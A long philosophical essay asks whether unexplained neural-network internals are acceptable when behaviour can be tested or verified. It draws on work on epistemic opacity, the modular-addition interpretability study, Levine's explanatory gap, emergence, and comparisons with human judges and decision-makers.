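# Whether unexplained internals in AI systems are acceptable when their behaviour can be checked

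## What opacity means and the argument for accepting it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, coded as numbers, combines those numbers with the weights through a series of layers, and produces an output, such as a label, a forecast or the next word of a text. These networks now write prose and computer code, sort images and predict the shapes of proteins. Engineers can record every multiplication and addition between input and output, but for a large network nobody can fully explain, in terms a person can follow, why that arithmetic leads to one output rather than another.

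People rely on many things they cannot explain. One argument is that neural networks are another example, and that once people have checked how a network behaves, its unexplained internals are no reason to reject it. To judge this argument, we need to be clear about what remains unexplained and what the checking involves.

### What the makers specify

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule that the computer follows, whereas the makers of a neural network write a procedure for finding a rule. They choose the architecture (the number and size of the layers and how they connect), a set of examples, a measure of error called the loss, and a method for adjusting every weight to lower the loss. Then they run the method over the examples, often for thousands of rounds. The procedure and the data determine the final weights, and nobody chooses their values directly. These weights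 and the computations they carry out are the network's learned internals.

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) grants that a network can be seen as only a function with adjustable parameters, and its "learning" as only the fitting of those parameters to data, but he is interested in what the fitted function can then do. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, came within experimental accuracy in two thirds of the test cases of a 2020 competition. Biologists could trace almost every ingredient of its design to familiar methods, but that did not explain to them how proteins fold. A staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding project, had already remarked that the earlier AlphaFold improved prediction without directly improving anyone's understanding of how sequence relates to structure.

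Boge also separates two questions that the phrase "black box" combines. The first is how the network learned, or how training changed the function in response to the data. The second is what it learned, or which features of the data its outputs now depend on. Researchers can make progress on either question alone. For example, a physicist might remove a particle's mass from the data, see the network's accuracy collapse, and conclude that the network had depended on mass, without knowing how training produced that dependence. But if the network succeeds by using a feature for which humans don't yet have a concept, researchers can't readily say what it learned either.

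### Opaque to whom, and why

The standard definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), a paper in the philosophy of science. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t exactly when, at t, there is at least one "epistemically relevant" element of the process that X does not know. It is essentially opaque to X when X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. Studying the process can remove ordinary opacity but not essential opacity, which remains unless X's nature changes. Humphreys considered most simulations essentially opaque to human beings, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow.

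Calling a system opaque without saying to whom therefore leaves something out. What counts as relevant also varies from person to person. Humphreys notes that in a mathematical proof, one reader needs a certain step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to state.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition relies too heavily on the word "relevant". If a simulation is divided into a few large steps, a scientist may well know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. Nobody can know every step when the steps are single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. Durán and Formanek had tried to repair the definition by asking whether X can survey every step of the justification, which Beisbart takes to mean whether anyone can check the computation by hand. He finds this too narrow and proposes instead that a method is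 opaque to the degree that it is hard for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

That version suits trained networks better than the original does. An engineer with enough time and storage can log every multiplication, and so know every step, and still have no idea why the network labelled the picture "cat". A trained network is opaque in the sense that its steps can be recorded, but nobody can explain how they lead from input to output in terms a person can follow. Opacity also comes in degrees, as San Pedro argues at length in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*.

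The literature divides on whether opacity is permanent. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes systems that experts do not understand from systems that they could not possibly understand, and reserves the name "deep opacity" for the latter. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, holds that some opacity does not come from the limitations of the person. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, counts a system as opaque if no one can follow its steps in time to make a decision, and leaves open whether the obstacle is physical or just a matter of cost. Humphreys himself conceded that if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that now need a simulation, the opacity would disappear. The number of steps in a computation, including a neural network's, therefore does not by itself show that no short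 account of it exists.

Some systems are opaque for reasons other than technical complexity. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms that rank and classify people: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, lack of technical training in the person looking, and the characteristics and scale of machine learning itself. Müller's "shallow opacity" means that the owner could explain a decision but does not. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone thinks this is the most common case in practice. His essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (June 2026) describes nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after an acute illness. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about the tool, but in March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it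 to hand over internal documents.

A court order can end secrecy about an AI system, and a statistics course can make up for a lack of training, but neither helps when a network's own engineers cannot explain it. The argument for accepting unexplained internals applies only to this last kind of opacity. It does not justify secrecy, because a company that withholds its system's error rates removes the evidence the argument depends on.

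### Testing, monitoring and verifying

"Checking behaviour" covers several activities. One is testing, which happens before anyone relies on the system. An evaluator picks cases, runs them and counts the errors. A failure at this stage harms nobody outside the test, but the evaluator has to guess which cases will come up later.

Monitoring checks a system on real cases during use, so it reveals errors only after they have occurred, and only if somebody is in a position to notice them. The nH Predict case shows how badly this can go. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's rate of denials for such care more than doubled after the tool went live. According to the lawsuit, appeals overturned roughly nine in ten contested denials, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Patients who appeal are not a random sample, so these figures don't show how many of the other denials were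 wrong. But they were alarming enough to justify an inquiry, and anyone could have acted on them without knowing the model's weights. Cofone similarly argues that the questions he would have buyers ask a vendor, such as what validation came before deployment and what monitoring follows it, don't require the mathematics of the model.

Verification checks each output by an independent method before anyone acts on it. If a network outputs the factors of a large number, multiplying them together shows whether they are correct. If it writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small proof-checking program can check the steps regardless of where they came from. Verification covers only the property being checked, so a piece of code may pass every test of its arithmetic and also delete a file.

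Verifying an output justifies trust in that output, however poor the system's record, but gives little reason to trust the next one. Testing and monitoring support expectations about outputs that nobody has checked, which is what trusting a system means. Even so, a tool that errs once in a thousand times may be wrong in any given case. Someone who verifies every output hardly needs to trust the system, so the question of its internals loses most of its importance for them. The question becomes pressing when verification is too slow or too expensive, or when there is no independent way to verify the output.

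### A network whose every input can be checked

One small network from 2023 illustrates all these distinctions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which is addition on a loop, as with the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, one adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A transformer is the type of network that underlies today's language models, and this one had roughly 226,000 weights, based on the dimensions they list. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

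Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100 per cent, while accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low. The network had in effect stored a table of answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on these unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

Anyone who wants to rely on such a network does not need to understand its weights. A computer can run all 12,769 pairs and compare the answers with ordinary arithmetic. If they all match, and the weights stay fixed and the hardware works, no untested case remains in which a hidden fault could appear. If a few do not match, the user has a complete list of the exceptions.

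Nanda and colleagues went on to explain the network anyway, by mechanistic interpretability, which is research that explains a network's behaviour by identifying and intervening on its internal parts. They found that it adds by rotation. It represents each number a as an angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the frequency. It combines the angles for a and b using the school identity

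cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

together with its counterpart for the sine. Then, for every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With one frequency the runner-up would score almost as high, about 0.998. The network uses five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results, so that the waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. For 100 + 50, if the five count equally, the candidate 37 scores 5, and its neighbour 38 scores about −2.

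To check whether the network uses this pattern, rather than an analyst merely being able to find it there, they removed parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the errors markedly worse, while deleting everything except those five improved performance, cutting the loss by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

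This explanation did not make the sums any more trustworthy, since every one had already been checked. It did show why a network trained on less than a third of the table could complete the rest. It also showed that the general method had been forming for about 8,000 passes before the change was visible in the network's accuracy. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, performance on both the training pairs and the unseen pairs hardly changed. But when the researchers removed the five frequencies and measured the effect, they found that the network's success on the training pairs increasingly depended on them. The sudden improvement came only as training removed the memorised answers. Even knowing this, the researchers could not have predicted when it would happen.

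Other work has both supported and complicated the finding. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for 113 elements as one instance of a wider family of mathematical operations. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found transformers solve modular addition by either of two methods, a "Clock" algorithm that resembles reading a clock face and a less familiar one nicknamed "Pizza". A user therefore cannot tell from correct answers which method produced them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change from stored answers to a general method as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". A user who has checked all the pairs does not need to decide whether "understanding" is the right word.

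The reverse engineering took a great deal of manual effort on a tiny network with a single task, and Nanda and colleagues warned that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder problems. Researchers have since explained parts of far larger models, but not whole ones.

Exhaustive checking is even less feasible for larger networks such as language models, so evaluators can test only a sample of a model's behaviour. A language model takes text as input, broken into short pieces called tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible inputs of just ten tokens. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^21 years, and real inputs run to thousands of tokens. Many requests also have no table of right answers, and a model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same request well once and badly the next time.

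### The parity argument

The case for accepting unexplained internals rests on a comparison that people have made casually for years. KMWorld's *Deep learning and ignorance* describes how Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, responded to a columnist who had written about the inscrutability of deep learning. O'Reilly agreed, but replied that he could not explain his own ability to catch a ball either. Humphreys pointed to a similar, older dispute over whether users of a scientific instrument must know what goes on inside it to know that its display represents something real. The full argument has three premises.

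1. People rightly rely on some things that nobody can explain.
2. What makes this reliance right is that people have observed how those things behave and found the behaviour regular.
3. People can observe the behaviour of a learned system in the same way and to the same degree.

Therefore, unexplained internals are no further reason against relying on a learned system whose behaviour people have checked.

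The name "parity argument" fits because the argument is for equal treatment. It is a reconstruction from premises that different people have defended, and someone may accept one of them and reject the conclusion. Someone who accepts the conclusion can still object to a system on any other ground, such as a bad test result, and can still want explanations for scientific or other purposes. For the argument to work, the second premise must mean that regular behaviour is all that reliance requires. If it were only one of several requirements, a learned system could meet it without meeting the others, and the conclusion would not follow.

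The first premise is true only if people rightly rely on something that lacks an explanation. The usual candidates are the primitives of physics, such as electric charge, which a theory uses to explain other things but does not itself explain, and the conscious mind, where a full description of the brain seems to leave an explanatory gap.

The second holds only if observed regularity is enough justification by itself, without background knowledge about the kind of thing being observed. Among philosophical views, it is closest to computational reliabilism, the view that we are justified in believing a reliable algorithm's outputs whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

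The third premise holds only if a learned system's observed behaviour is as good a guide to its unobserved behaviour as it is for the familiar things in the comparison. The modular-addition network more than meets this condition, because it can be tested on all 12,769 cases in which it could be used. Someone evaluating a language model has seen only a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and needs a reason to think the results extend to the rest.

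## Where explanation may stop in physics, in the mind and in a trained network

Electric charge, a primitive of physics, fits the first premise of the parity argument well. Physicists can calculate very precisely how charged particles attract and repel one another, and engineers use those calculations to design power grids, but no accepted theory derives charge from something that is not already a charge of some kind.

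Conscious experience is the other usual candidate for a point where explanation stops, because it is hard to explain what it is like to be in pain or to see red. At least one philosopher also describes the abilities of trained networks as brute facts, meaning facts with no further explanation. Whether a comparison with physics or the mind helps the argument depends on why explanation stops there and whether it stops in a network for the same reason.

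### Heat, water and pain

The current debate about the mind grew out of Saul Kripke's argument about identity statements, such as "heat is the motion of molecules" and "pain is the firing of C-fibres". C-fibres are a type of nerve fibre, which philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever physical state accompanies pain. Kripke held that an identity of this kind, if true, could not have been false, so if heat is the motion of molecules, neither could exist without the other. But people seem able to imagine heat without moving molecules, and pain without C-fibres. Kripke's explanation for heat was that people are really imagining something else that feels warm and makes mercury expand. The same explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

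Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, kept Kripke's contrast but drew a weaker conclusion. He argued that what people can imagine is evidence about their understanding and may not show what is possible, so pain may be a physical state after all. He took the contrast to show that the two identities differ in how much they explain.

Before anyone knew about molecules, people identified heat by its effects, such as warming the skin, expanding the mercury in a thermometer and making some gases rise. Physics shows how moving molecules produce these effects, which leaves nothing in the idea of heat unexplained. The idea of pain also includes effects, such as warning of damage and making a person pull away. Physiology can explain these in the same way, by showing how a sharp object excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibres, which set off the withdrawal. But pain also feels a certain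 way. Levine's explanatory gap is that nothing about the firing of C-fibres shows why pain should feel like that, rather than like something else or like nothing at all.

In his view, functionalism does not close the gap. Functionalists identify pain with whatever state plays pain's role, in neurons or in any other material. Ned Block imagined the nation of China carrying out the functional description of a mind in pain, and it seems quite possible that the nation as a whole would feel nothing. If so, a full account of pain's role also leaves out the feeling.

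In a later paper, *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine used the boiling point of water for the contrast. Molecules of H2O move at various speeds, and some near the surface move fast enough to escape the forces that hold the liquid together. As the water gets hotter, more escape and the vapour pressure rises. When it equals atmospheric pressure, large bubbles form inside the liquid and the water boils. Levine claims that nobody who knows enough of this story can conceive of H2O failing to boil at 212°F (100°C) at sea level while the rest of chemistry stays the same. H2O could not fail to behave like water, though some other substance might behave like it too. People can, however, conceive of pain occurring without the fibres, or of the fibres being present without pain.

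He drew a general test from this. A mechanism explains a capacity only if we cannot conceive of a creature that has the mechanism but lacks the capacity. If we can, we have not yet found what distinguishes creatures with the capacity from those without it.

The gravitational constant G, which sets the strength of gravity, does not follow from any deeper law, yet hardly anyone finds falling bodies mysterious for that reason. Levine himself raised the objection that the link between C-fibres and pain could be accepted as a brute fact in the same way. He replied that G belongs to the basic level of physics, whereas experience appears only in highly organised physical systems. At that level, a materialist should expect to find a mechanism, describable in basic physical terms, that makes the phenomenon intelligible. Levine admitted that he had no theory of intelligibility for deciding when it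 is appropriate to demand an explanation. His reply therefore gives a reason to expect an explanation of pain but does not prove that there must be one.

### Replies to Levine

David Chalmers accepts that the gap exists and proposes to treat experience as basic. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2003) asks why the physical processes in a brain do not take place "in the dark", without any experience. He thinks no description of physical processes can answer this, because such descriptions explain only structure and function. His model is nineteenth-century physics, in which Maxwell and others could not explain electromagnetism by mechanical principles, so they treated charge and electromagnetic forces as basic and stated laws for them. Chalmers would do the same for experience, with laws connecting it to physical processes. Such a theory would not explain why experience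 exists at all, just as physics does not explain why matter exists.

This proposal gives up the materialism that Levine was trying to accommodate. But according to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, Levine has since moved towards strong emergentism, the view that experience is something new that the physical facts do not determine, and towards treating subjective experience as a primitive relation.

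David Papineau rejects the demand for an explanation, as do Block and Robert Stalnaker. They hold that identities don't have explanations. Someone who learns that the Morning Star and the Evening Star are both Venus can ask how astronomers found this out, or why the planet appears at two different times of day, but can't sensibly ask why Venus is Venus. Likewise, if pain is the firing of C-fibres, rather than something that always accompanies it, there is no connection between the two to explain. Levine would probably reply that scientists accepted "water is H2O" because it explained so much about water, whereas identifying pain with the firing of C-fibres explains nothing comparable about how pain feels.

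Papineau, like Brian Loar and Katalin Balog, also adopts the phenomenal concept strategy, which tries to explain why the question about pain seems so compelling. On this view, there is only one physical state, but people have two very different concepts of it. They acquire one by studying nerves and the other by being in pain. The second carries no information about causes, so no amount of reasoning about nerves will lead to it. Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary learns every physical fact about colour vision inside a black-and-white room, then walks out and sees something red. She seems to learn a new fact, but defenders of the strategy say she gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Levine gives a similar diagnosis, tracing the gap to concepts that do not describe causal roles, but he still considers it a serious failing of physicalist theories that they cannot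 explain how experience feels.

The parity argument does not require choosing among these positions. They all concern one kind of explanatory failure, in which someone has a complete physical account and the thing to be explained still does not seem to follow from it.

### Gaps between atoms and molecules

A more radical reply says that nothing has the sort of explanation people ask of the mind, which would help the parity argument if it worked. In *The Ground Between the Gaps*, Schaffer (2017) examines the supposedly easy case in Levine's contrast, the step from atoms to molecules. When two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom are bonded together, there is a question whether they make up a further thing, a molecule. Some metaphysicians, called mereological nihilists, say that parts never make up a further thing and that only the most basic things exist, in various arrangements. Schaffer leans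 towards the opposite view, that any things whatever make up a whole, but he argues that nihilism is consistent and that neither reasoning nor observation can rule it out.

So someone who knew everything about the atoms would still need a principle about when parts make up a whole to get from the atoms to the molecule. Schaffer calls this a principle of grounding. It connects the atoms to the molecule much as a law of nature connects the rock's impact to the shattered window. If even chemistry needs such principles, then a principle connecting brain states to experiences is not unusual, and the gap that Levine found gives no special reason to doubt that experience is physical.

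Aleksiev, in *Lightweight and Heavyweight Anti-Physicalism*, answers that Schaffer's gap depends on what one takes a molecule to be. In Philip Goff's example, if people are dancing and drinking together, there is a party, and nobody needs an extra principle to get from the revellers to the party. Chalmers and Goff likewise think a molecule is nothing over and above its bonded atoms. The gap arises only if one counts the molecule as an additional item in the world, as Schaffer does. Schaffer anticipated this reply and objected that if the meanings of words suffice to get from atoms to molecules, they should also suffice to get from neurons to misery. Aleksiev replies that this assumes what is in dispute, which is whether misery is nothing over and above neurons.

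Aleksiev then grants, for the sake of argument, that gaps are everywhere, but says that they still differ in kind. A full description of a water molecule has to mention its atoms and their bonds, so the molecule's own nature reveals what it is made from. Reflecting on pain reveals nothing similar, and as far as a person could tell from their pain alone, their body might be made of ectoplasm. Aleksiev calls this second kind of gap "deeply opaque", and argues that it needs an explanation because it is more mysterious than the others and an exception among them. He does not claim to have refuted Schaffer, who could reply that the way pain feels does not reveal pain's whole nature. But Schaffer would then be defending the phenomenal concept strategy, and consciousness would be a special case again.

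Aleksiev's distinction seems right. Schaffer is also committed to the view that a world with the basic particles but no molecules would look exactly like ours. No prediction about water therefore depends on the missing principle, which makes his gap even less useful to the parity argument. The same gap would also exist between a clock and its gears, yet a clockmaker can explain how the clock keeps time. Nobody can give a comparable explanation of how a large network writes a paragraph, so what is missing for the network isn't a principle of composition.

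### What makes a primitive legitimate

None of these philosophers lists conditions under which explanation may stop, but they rely on some shared ideas about when it may when they disagree over pain. The example of charge illustrates these ideas.

The first condition for stopping at a fact is that nothing deeper is known that would explain it. Maxwell's generation accepted charge as basic only after attempts to explain electromagnetism mechanically had failed. Any such stopping place is provisional, because a later theory can always go further. The laws relating the temperature, pressure and volume of gases were a reasonable place to stop until physicists could explain them by molecules.

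A good primitive is also simple. Charge is a single quantity with no known internal arrangement, and every electron carries the same amount of it. A handful of equations cover every charged object that anyone has examined. Chalmers expects his proposed laws of experience to be similarly simple, and contrasts the simplicity of basic physics with the messiness of biology. But nobody has yet written down his proposed laws, so it is not known whether they would be simple.

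Finally, a primitive has to help explain other things. Physicists leave charge itself unexplained, but they use it to explain chemical bonds, lightning, radio, light and thousands of other things. If they had to add a new basic quantity for each phenomenon, they would only be listing phenomena without explaining them.

These conditions also help explain why it is reasonable to rely on charge. We can infer from experiments on some electrons how electrons will behave in a wire that nobody has tested, because all electrons are alike and the same few laws cover them all. This reliance is supported by a simple theory and a long record of testing it in many different settings. So charge makes the first premise of the parity argument true, but it is an awkward example for the second, which says that observed regularity alone is enough.

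### Applying the tests to a learned mechanism

Suppose a trained network labels most photographs of cats "cat". Its weights contain a mechanism for this, a set of parts whose interactions produce the label. Could a user treat this mechanism as a primitive, without explaining it further?

A trained network fails the condition that nothing deeper is known, because anyone with access to it has the value of every weight and the rule by which each unit combines its inputs. It also isn't simple, since a large network has billions of weights.

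The question about laws is harder to answer. The rules of arithmetic are completely general, and the equations of a network's architecture may fit on a page. But the values of the weights distinguish a network that recognises cats from one that recognises tumours, and these are specific to one network. Training the same architecture again from different starting values gives different weights. A finding about how one network recognises cats therefore need not hold for the next, whereas a finding about one electron's charge holds for all electrons. The ability to label cats also explains very little beyond the labels on photographs of cats.

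The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 are better candidates for general laws about networks. They found that a language model's average error in predicting text falls as a fixed power of the number of its weights, the amount of data and the amount of computation, over ranges of more than a million to one. This regularity is simple and wide in scope, but it concerns an average and does not indicate how a particular network will respond to a particular request. Kaplan and colleagues also did not treat it as the point where explanation stops. They compared it to the gas laws, which physicists had explained in terms of molecules, and hoped that someone would find a similar underlying theory.

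So a learned mechanism makes a poor primitive, but it does very well on Levine's test of explanation. Given the weights, the numbers that code the photograph and the rules of arithmetic, we cannot conceive of the network producing a different output, any more than we can conceive of 7 × 8 failing to be 56. The output follows with the same necessity as the boiling of water, and arguably with more, because we don't have to hold the rest of chemistry constant.

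People still do not understand how the network produces its output, even though the output follows from its parts. Levine noticed in his first paper that deducing a fact from laws is not enough to make it intelligible. The difference between deducing and understanding rarely matters in the debate about consciousness, because Chalmers and others ask what an ideal reasoner with unlimited memory and patience could work out. Such a reasoner could work out everything a network does from its weights but, according to Chalmers, could not work out what pain feels like from the brain's physics.

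People therefore lack a short explanation of the network, one that leaves out most of the arithmetic and keeps the part that matters. Nanda and colleagues gave such an explanation when they described a network's modular addition as rotation around a circle. They found this pattern in the weights and did not have to add anything to the laws of arithmetic.

We can accept an electron's charge without an explanation because the electron has no known inner workings that could surprise us. A trained network does have inner workings, and more than one method could produce the answers it has given on every input tested so far. If we leave the network unexplained, we ignore facts about those workings that might affect what it does next. Checking its behaviour might still be enough to justify relying on it, but the reason for accepting charge without an explanation doesn't simply carry over.

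### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers call a property of a whole emergent when none of the parts has it alone. The word covers two different claims. A property is weakly emergent, a term Mark Bedau introduced, if it follows from the parts and their rules but can be derived only by simulating the process step by step. His examples were cellular automata, which are grids of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Even when the rule fits in a sentence, there may be no way to find the pattern after a thousand steps except to run all thousand. A property is strongly emergent if it does not follow from the parts and their rules at all, so that even a reasoner who could run any simulation would need a further law to derive it. Chalmers holds that experience is strongly emergent.

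A very small network shows that a new ability need not involve any new law. Let the inputs x and y each be 0 or 1, and let the network have two inner units:

h₁ = max(0, x + y)

h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

If both inputs are 0, both units give 0 and so does the output. If exactly one input is 1, then h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and the output is 1. If both are 1, then h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and the output is 0. The network can therefore detect when exactly one input is on, and this ability follows completely from its parts. Neither unit has the ability by itself, because a unit's output never falls as more inputs turn on.

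Nobody can do the sums for billions of weights on paper, but a computer does them every time it runs a network, deriving the behaviour of the whole from the parts. It uses only the weights, the input and the rules of arithmetic. If a network's abilities were strongly emergent, these would not be enough to determine the output, and computers would produce results that their arithmetic did not account for. Engineers have found no such results.

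Many systems add randomness. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a separate procedure picks one partly by chance. The probabilities still follow from the weights and the input, and anyone who records the random draws can reproduce the text. Hardware also introduces small variations, because processors working in parallel may add rounded numbers in a different order, but fixing the order removes the variations.

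### Whether a network's abilities are brute facts

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) argues that the abilities of large language models are emergent. Havlík writes that emergent phenomena in general have the status of "brute empirical facts", which depend on a lower level but form a new order with its own laws. He argues that a network's abilities fit this description because nobody can infer them from the behaviour of its units, or infer the behaviour of the units from the abilities. In his example, the ability to recognise cats is spread across the weights and belongs to no single neuron or layer. He compares this with thermodynamics, whose laws, some philosophers of physics maintain, cannot be derived from the behaviour of molecules without observations of the gas as a whole.

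As part of his evidence, Havlík cites a training experiment by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion could affect the trained network as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. This sensitivity explains why nobody can predict exactly which weights training will produce. But the weights stay fixed once training is over, and Havlík grants that such a network is in theory deterministic.

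Havlík also discusses abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the choice of measure produces many of these jumps. Suppose a ten-word answer counts as right only if every word is right, and the model gets each word right independently with the same probability. If larger models raise that probability steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers goes from about 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent, so steady progress on each word looks like a sudden jump. Du and colleagues replied that some jumps remain even on continuous measures, with models performing no better than guessing on certain tasks until their training error falls below a threshold. Havlík thinks both sides define emergence too much by the shape of a graph, and he has a point, because a smooth improvement may be as hard to explain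 as a jump, and even a jump that nobody predicted may follow from the weights.

Havlík explains underivability through Bedau's weak emergence, and suggests that a network's abilities may be impossible to derive except by training it. That is plausible, but a weakly emergent property is not a brute fact, because it has an explanation in terms of its parts, even if that explanation is too long for anyone to follow. The comparison with thermodynamics doesn't show that a network's abilities are brute facts either. Physicists may have to add something to molecular theory to get the gas laws, but a computer needs only the weights, the input and arithmetic to run a network. Havlík is right that a list of what each neuron does is a poor explanation of what a network can do. But his stronger claim, that even in principle there is no satisfactory way to get from one to the other, conflicts with the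 modular-addition network, for which researchers have done it.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, reaches a similar view in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, starting from the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea of a spontaneous order, an organised system that nobody designed, such as a market. Ball also counts evolved organisms, brains and crystals as spontaneous orders. He includes neural networks because developers set up a search for whatever works and do not design what it finds. Such orders, he says, are "almost always inscrutable". He supports this with Stephen Wolfram's notion of computational irreducibility, which describes processes whose outcomes cannot be learned any faster than by running them. Ball stresses that researchers can measure everything inside a network with perfect precision and still fail to understand it. He concludes that regulations that call for perfect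 explanations of neural networks are unlikely to age well, although he expects engineers to make the networks fairly predictable.

The advice about regulation may well be sound, but the argument for it is weaker than it seems, because how order arises doesn't settle whether it has a short explanation. Physicists can explain the cubic shape of salt crystals by how two kinds of ion pack together. Evolution produced the heart by trial and error, and students can learn in an afternoon how its chambers and valves move blood. Training produced the modular-addition network by the same kind of search that Ball describes, and the network turned out to contain a method that can be stated with school trigonometry. A language model is vastly more complicated, and much of it may have no such summary. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic whom Ball quotes, has suggested that a large share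 of what networks represent may be rare features that researchers cannot in practice detect. But that is a conjecture about how much will stay hidden, and nobody has proved that trained language models are computationally irreducible.

If Ball and Wolfram are right, irreducibility would excuse engineers for failing to explain a network, since there would be no short explanation to find. They could still check the network by running it, but they would learn less from each check. Someone who knows that a network adds by rotation can say why the method will work on pairs that nobody has tried. If no short description of the method exists, users have only the tested cases and whatever statistical reasons they can find for generalising from them. So the more inscrutable the internals are, the more the parity argument depends on its third premise, that people can observe a learned system as well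 as they observe the familiar things it is compared with.

### The question that a gap about experience bears on

The mystery of consciousness supports the parity argument less than it first appears to, because relying on people rarely depends on solving it. When Tim O'Reilly said that he could not explain how he catches a ball, he was describing an ability. Chalmers counts explaining abilities among the "easy" problems, which ask how a system performs some function. These problems can take scientists decades, but finding a mechanism would solve them. A mechanism does not seem to explain why catching a ball feels like anything, but a teammate doesn't need to know that to predict whether O'Reilly will catch the next one. Any useful comparison between brains and networks would concern the unexplained mechanisms by which both get things right, and people may also have other reasons to rely on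 one another.

An explanatory gap about experience would bear on whether a network feels anything. The answer could matter a great deal to how people ought to treat the network, but it has no direct bearing on whether the network's translations are accurate.

Levine described the difficulty in 1983 with an example about aliens. Suppose we meet creatures that give every behavioural and functional sign of being in pain, but whose bodies run on hydraulics, with "D-valves" opening where our C-fibres fire. They feel no pain if pain is the firing of C-fibres, but they do if pain is either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves. Everything we can observe about them and about ourselves fits both hypotheses. If we could explain why C-fibre firing feels like pain, we would know which of its properties matter and could check whether the D-valves share them. Without that explanation, we don't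 know how similar to us a creature has to be to feel pain.

Testing a system's task outputs tells us less about it than Levine's observers knew about the aliens, since they knew what the aliens were made of and how their inner states worked. A translation score measures how well a system translates, and any score, from zero to perfect, is compatible with the system feeling something or feeling nothing. Asking the system whether it has experiences doesn't solve this problem, because its answer is another output, and a network trained on human writing can learn to describe pain from the many accounts written by people who felt it.

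Some philosophers would disagree. They think having experiences is just being able to discriminate among things and report on them, so suitable tests of behaviour could settle the matter. But on that view, a mechanism for discriminating and reporting would fully explain experience. There would be no explanatory gap, and the conscious mind could no longer serve in the parity argument as an example of something that resists explanation by its parts.

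## Whether machines should be held to a stricter standard than people

A patient who takes a surgeon's advice relies on a brain whose workings nobody can fully explain, and so does anyone who gets into a taxi. Our reliance on other people is the most familiar support for the parity argument's first premise, that we rightly rely on some things nobody can explain. If we accept unexplained workings in surgeons and taxi drivers, rejecting an equally accurate neural network because nobody can explain it looks like a double standard.

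### The case for a single standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, brought this complaint against several proposals for regulating AI. One came from a UK House of Lords committee, which in 2018 called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. It also wanted regulators to have the power to require more transparent systems in fields such as medicine, even if those systems were less accurate. But patients are harmed if a transparent tool misses tumours that an opaque one would have found.

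Nobody requires judges to explain the internal workings of their decisions. A judge passing sentence may list the factors she considered, such as the defendant's age and previous convictions, but she can't say how her brain arrived at the weight she gave each one. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's opinion about which witnesses to believe. Research that Zerilli and colleagues cite suggests that prejudicial news coverage affects judges about as much as it affects jurors, however hard both try to ignore it.

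People give reasons for their decisions, which can make them seem more transparent than they are. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it could have made a difference when asked directly.

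Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause them, much as a stranger would, rather than by observing the actual cause. The stocking study is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Ben Newell and David Shanks later argued that position may have affected choices only indirectly, through the order in which people inspected and compared the stockings. A shopper who praised the knit of the last pair could then have been honestly reporting how it seemed to her when she chose. Even so, she could not have named the factor that best predicted her choice.

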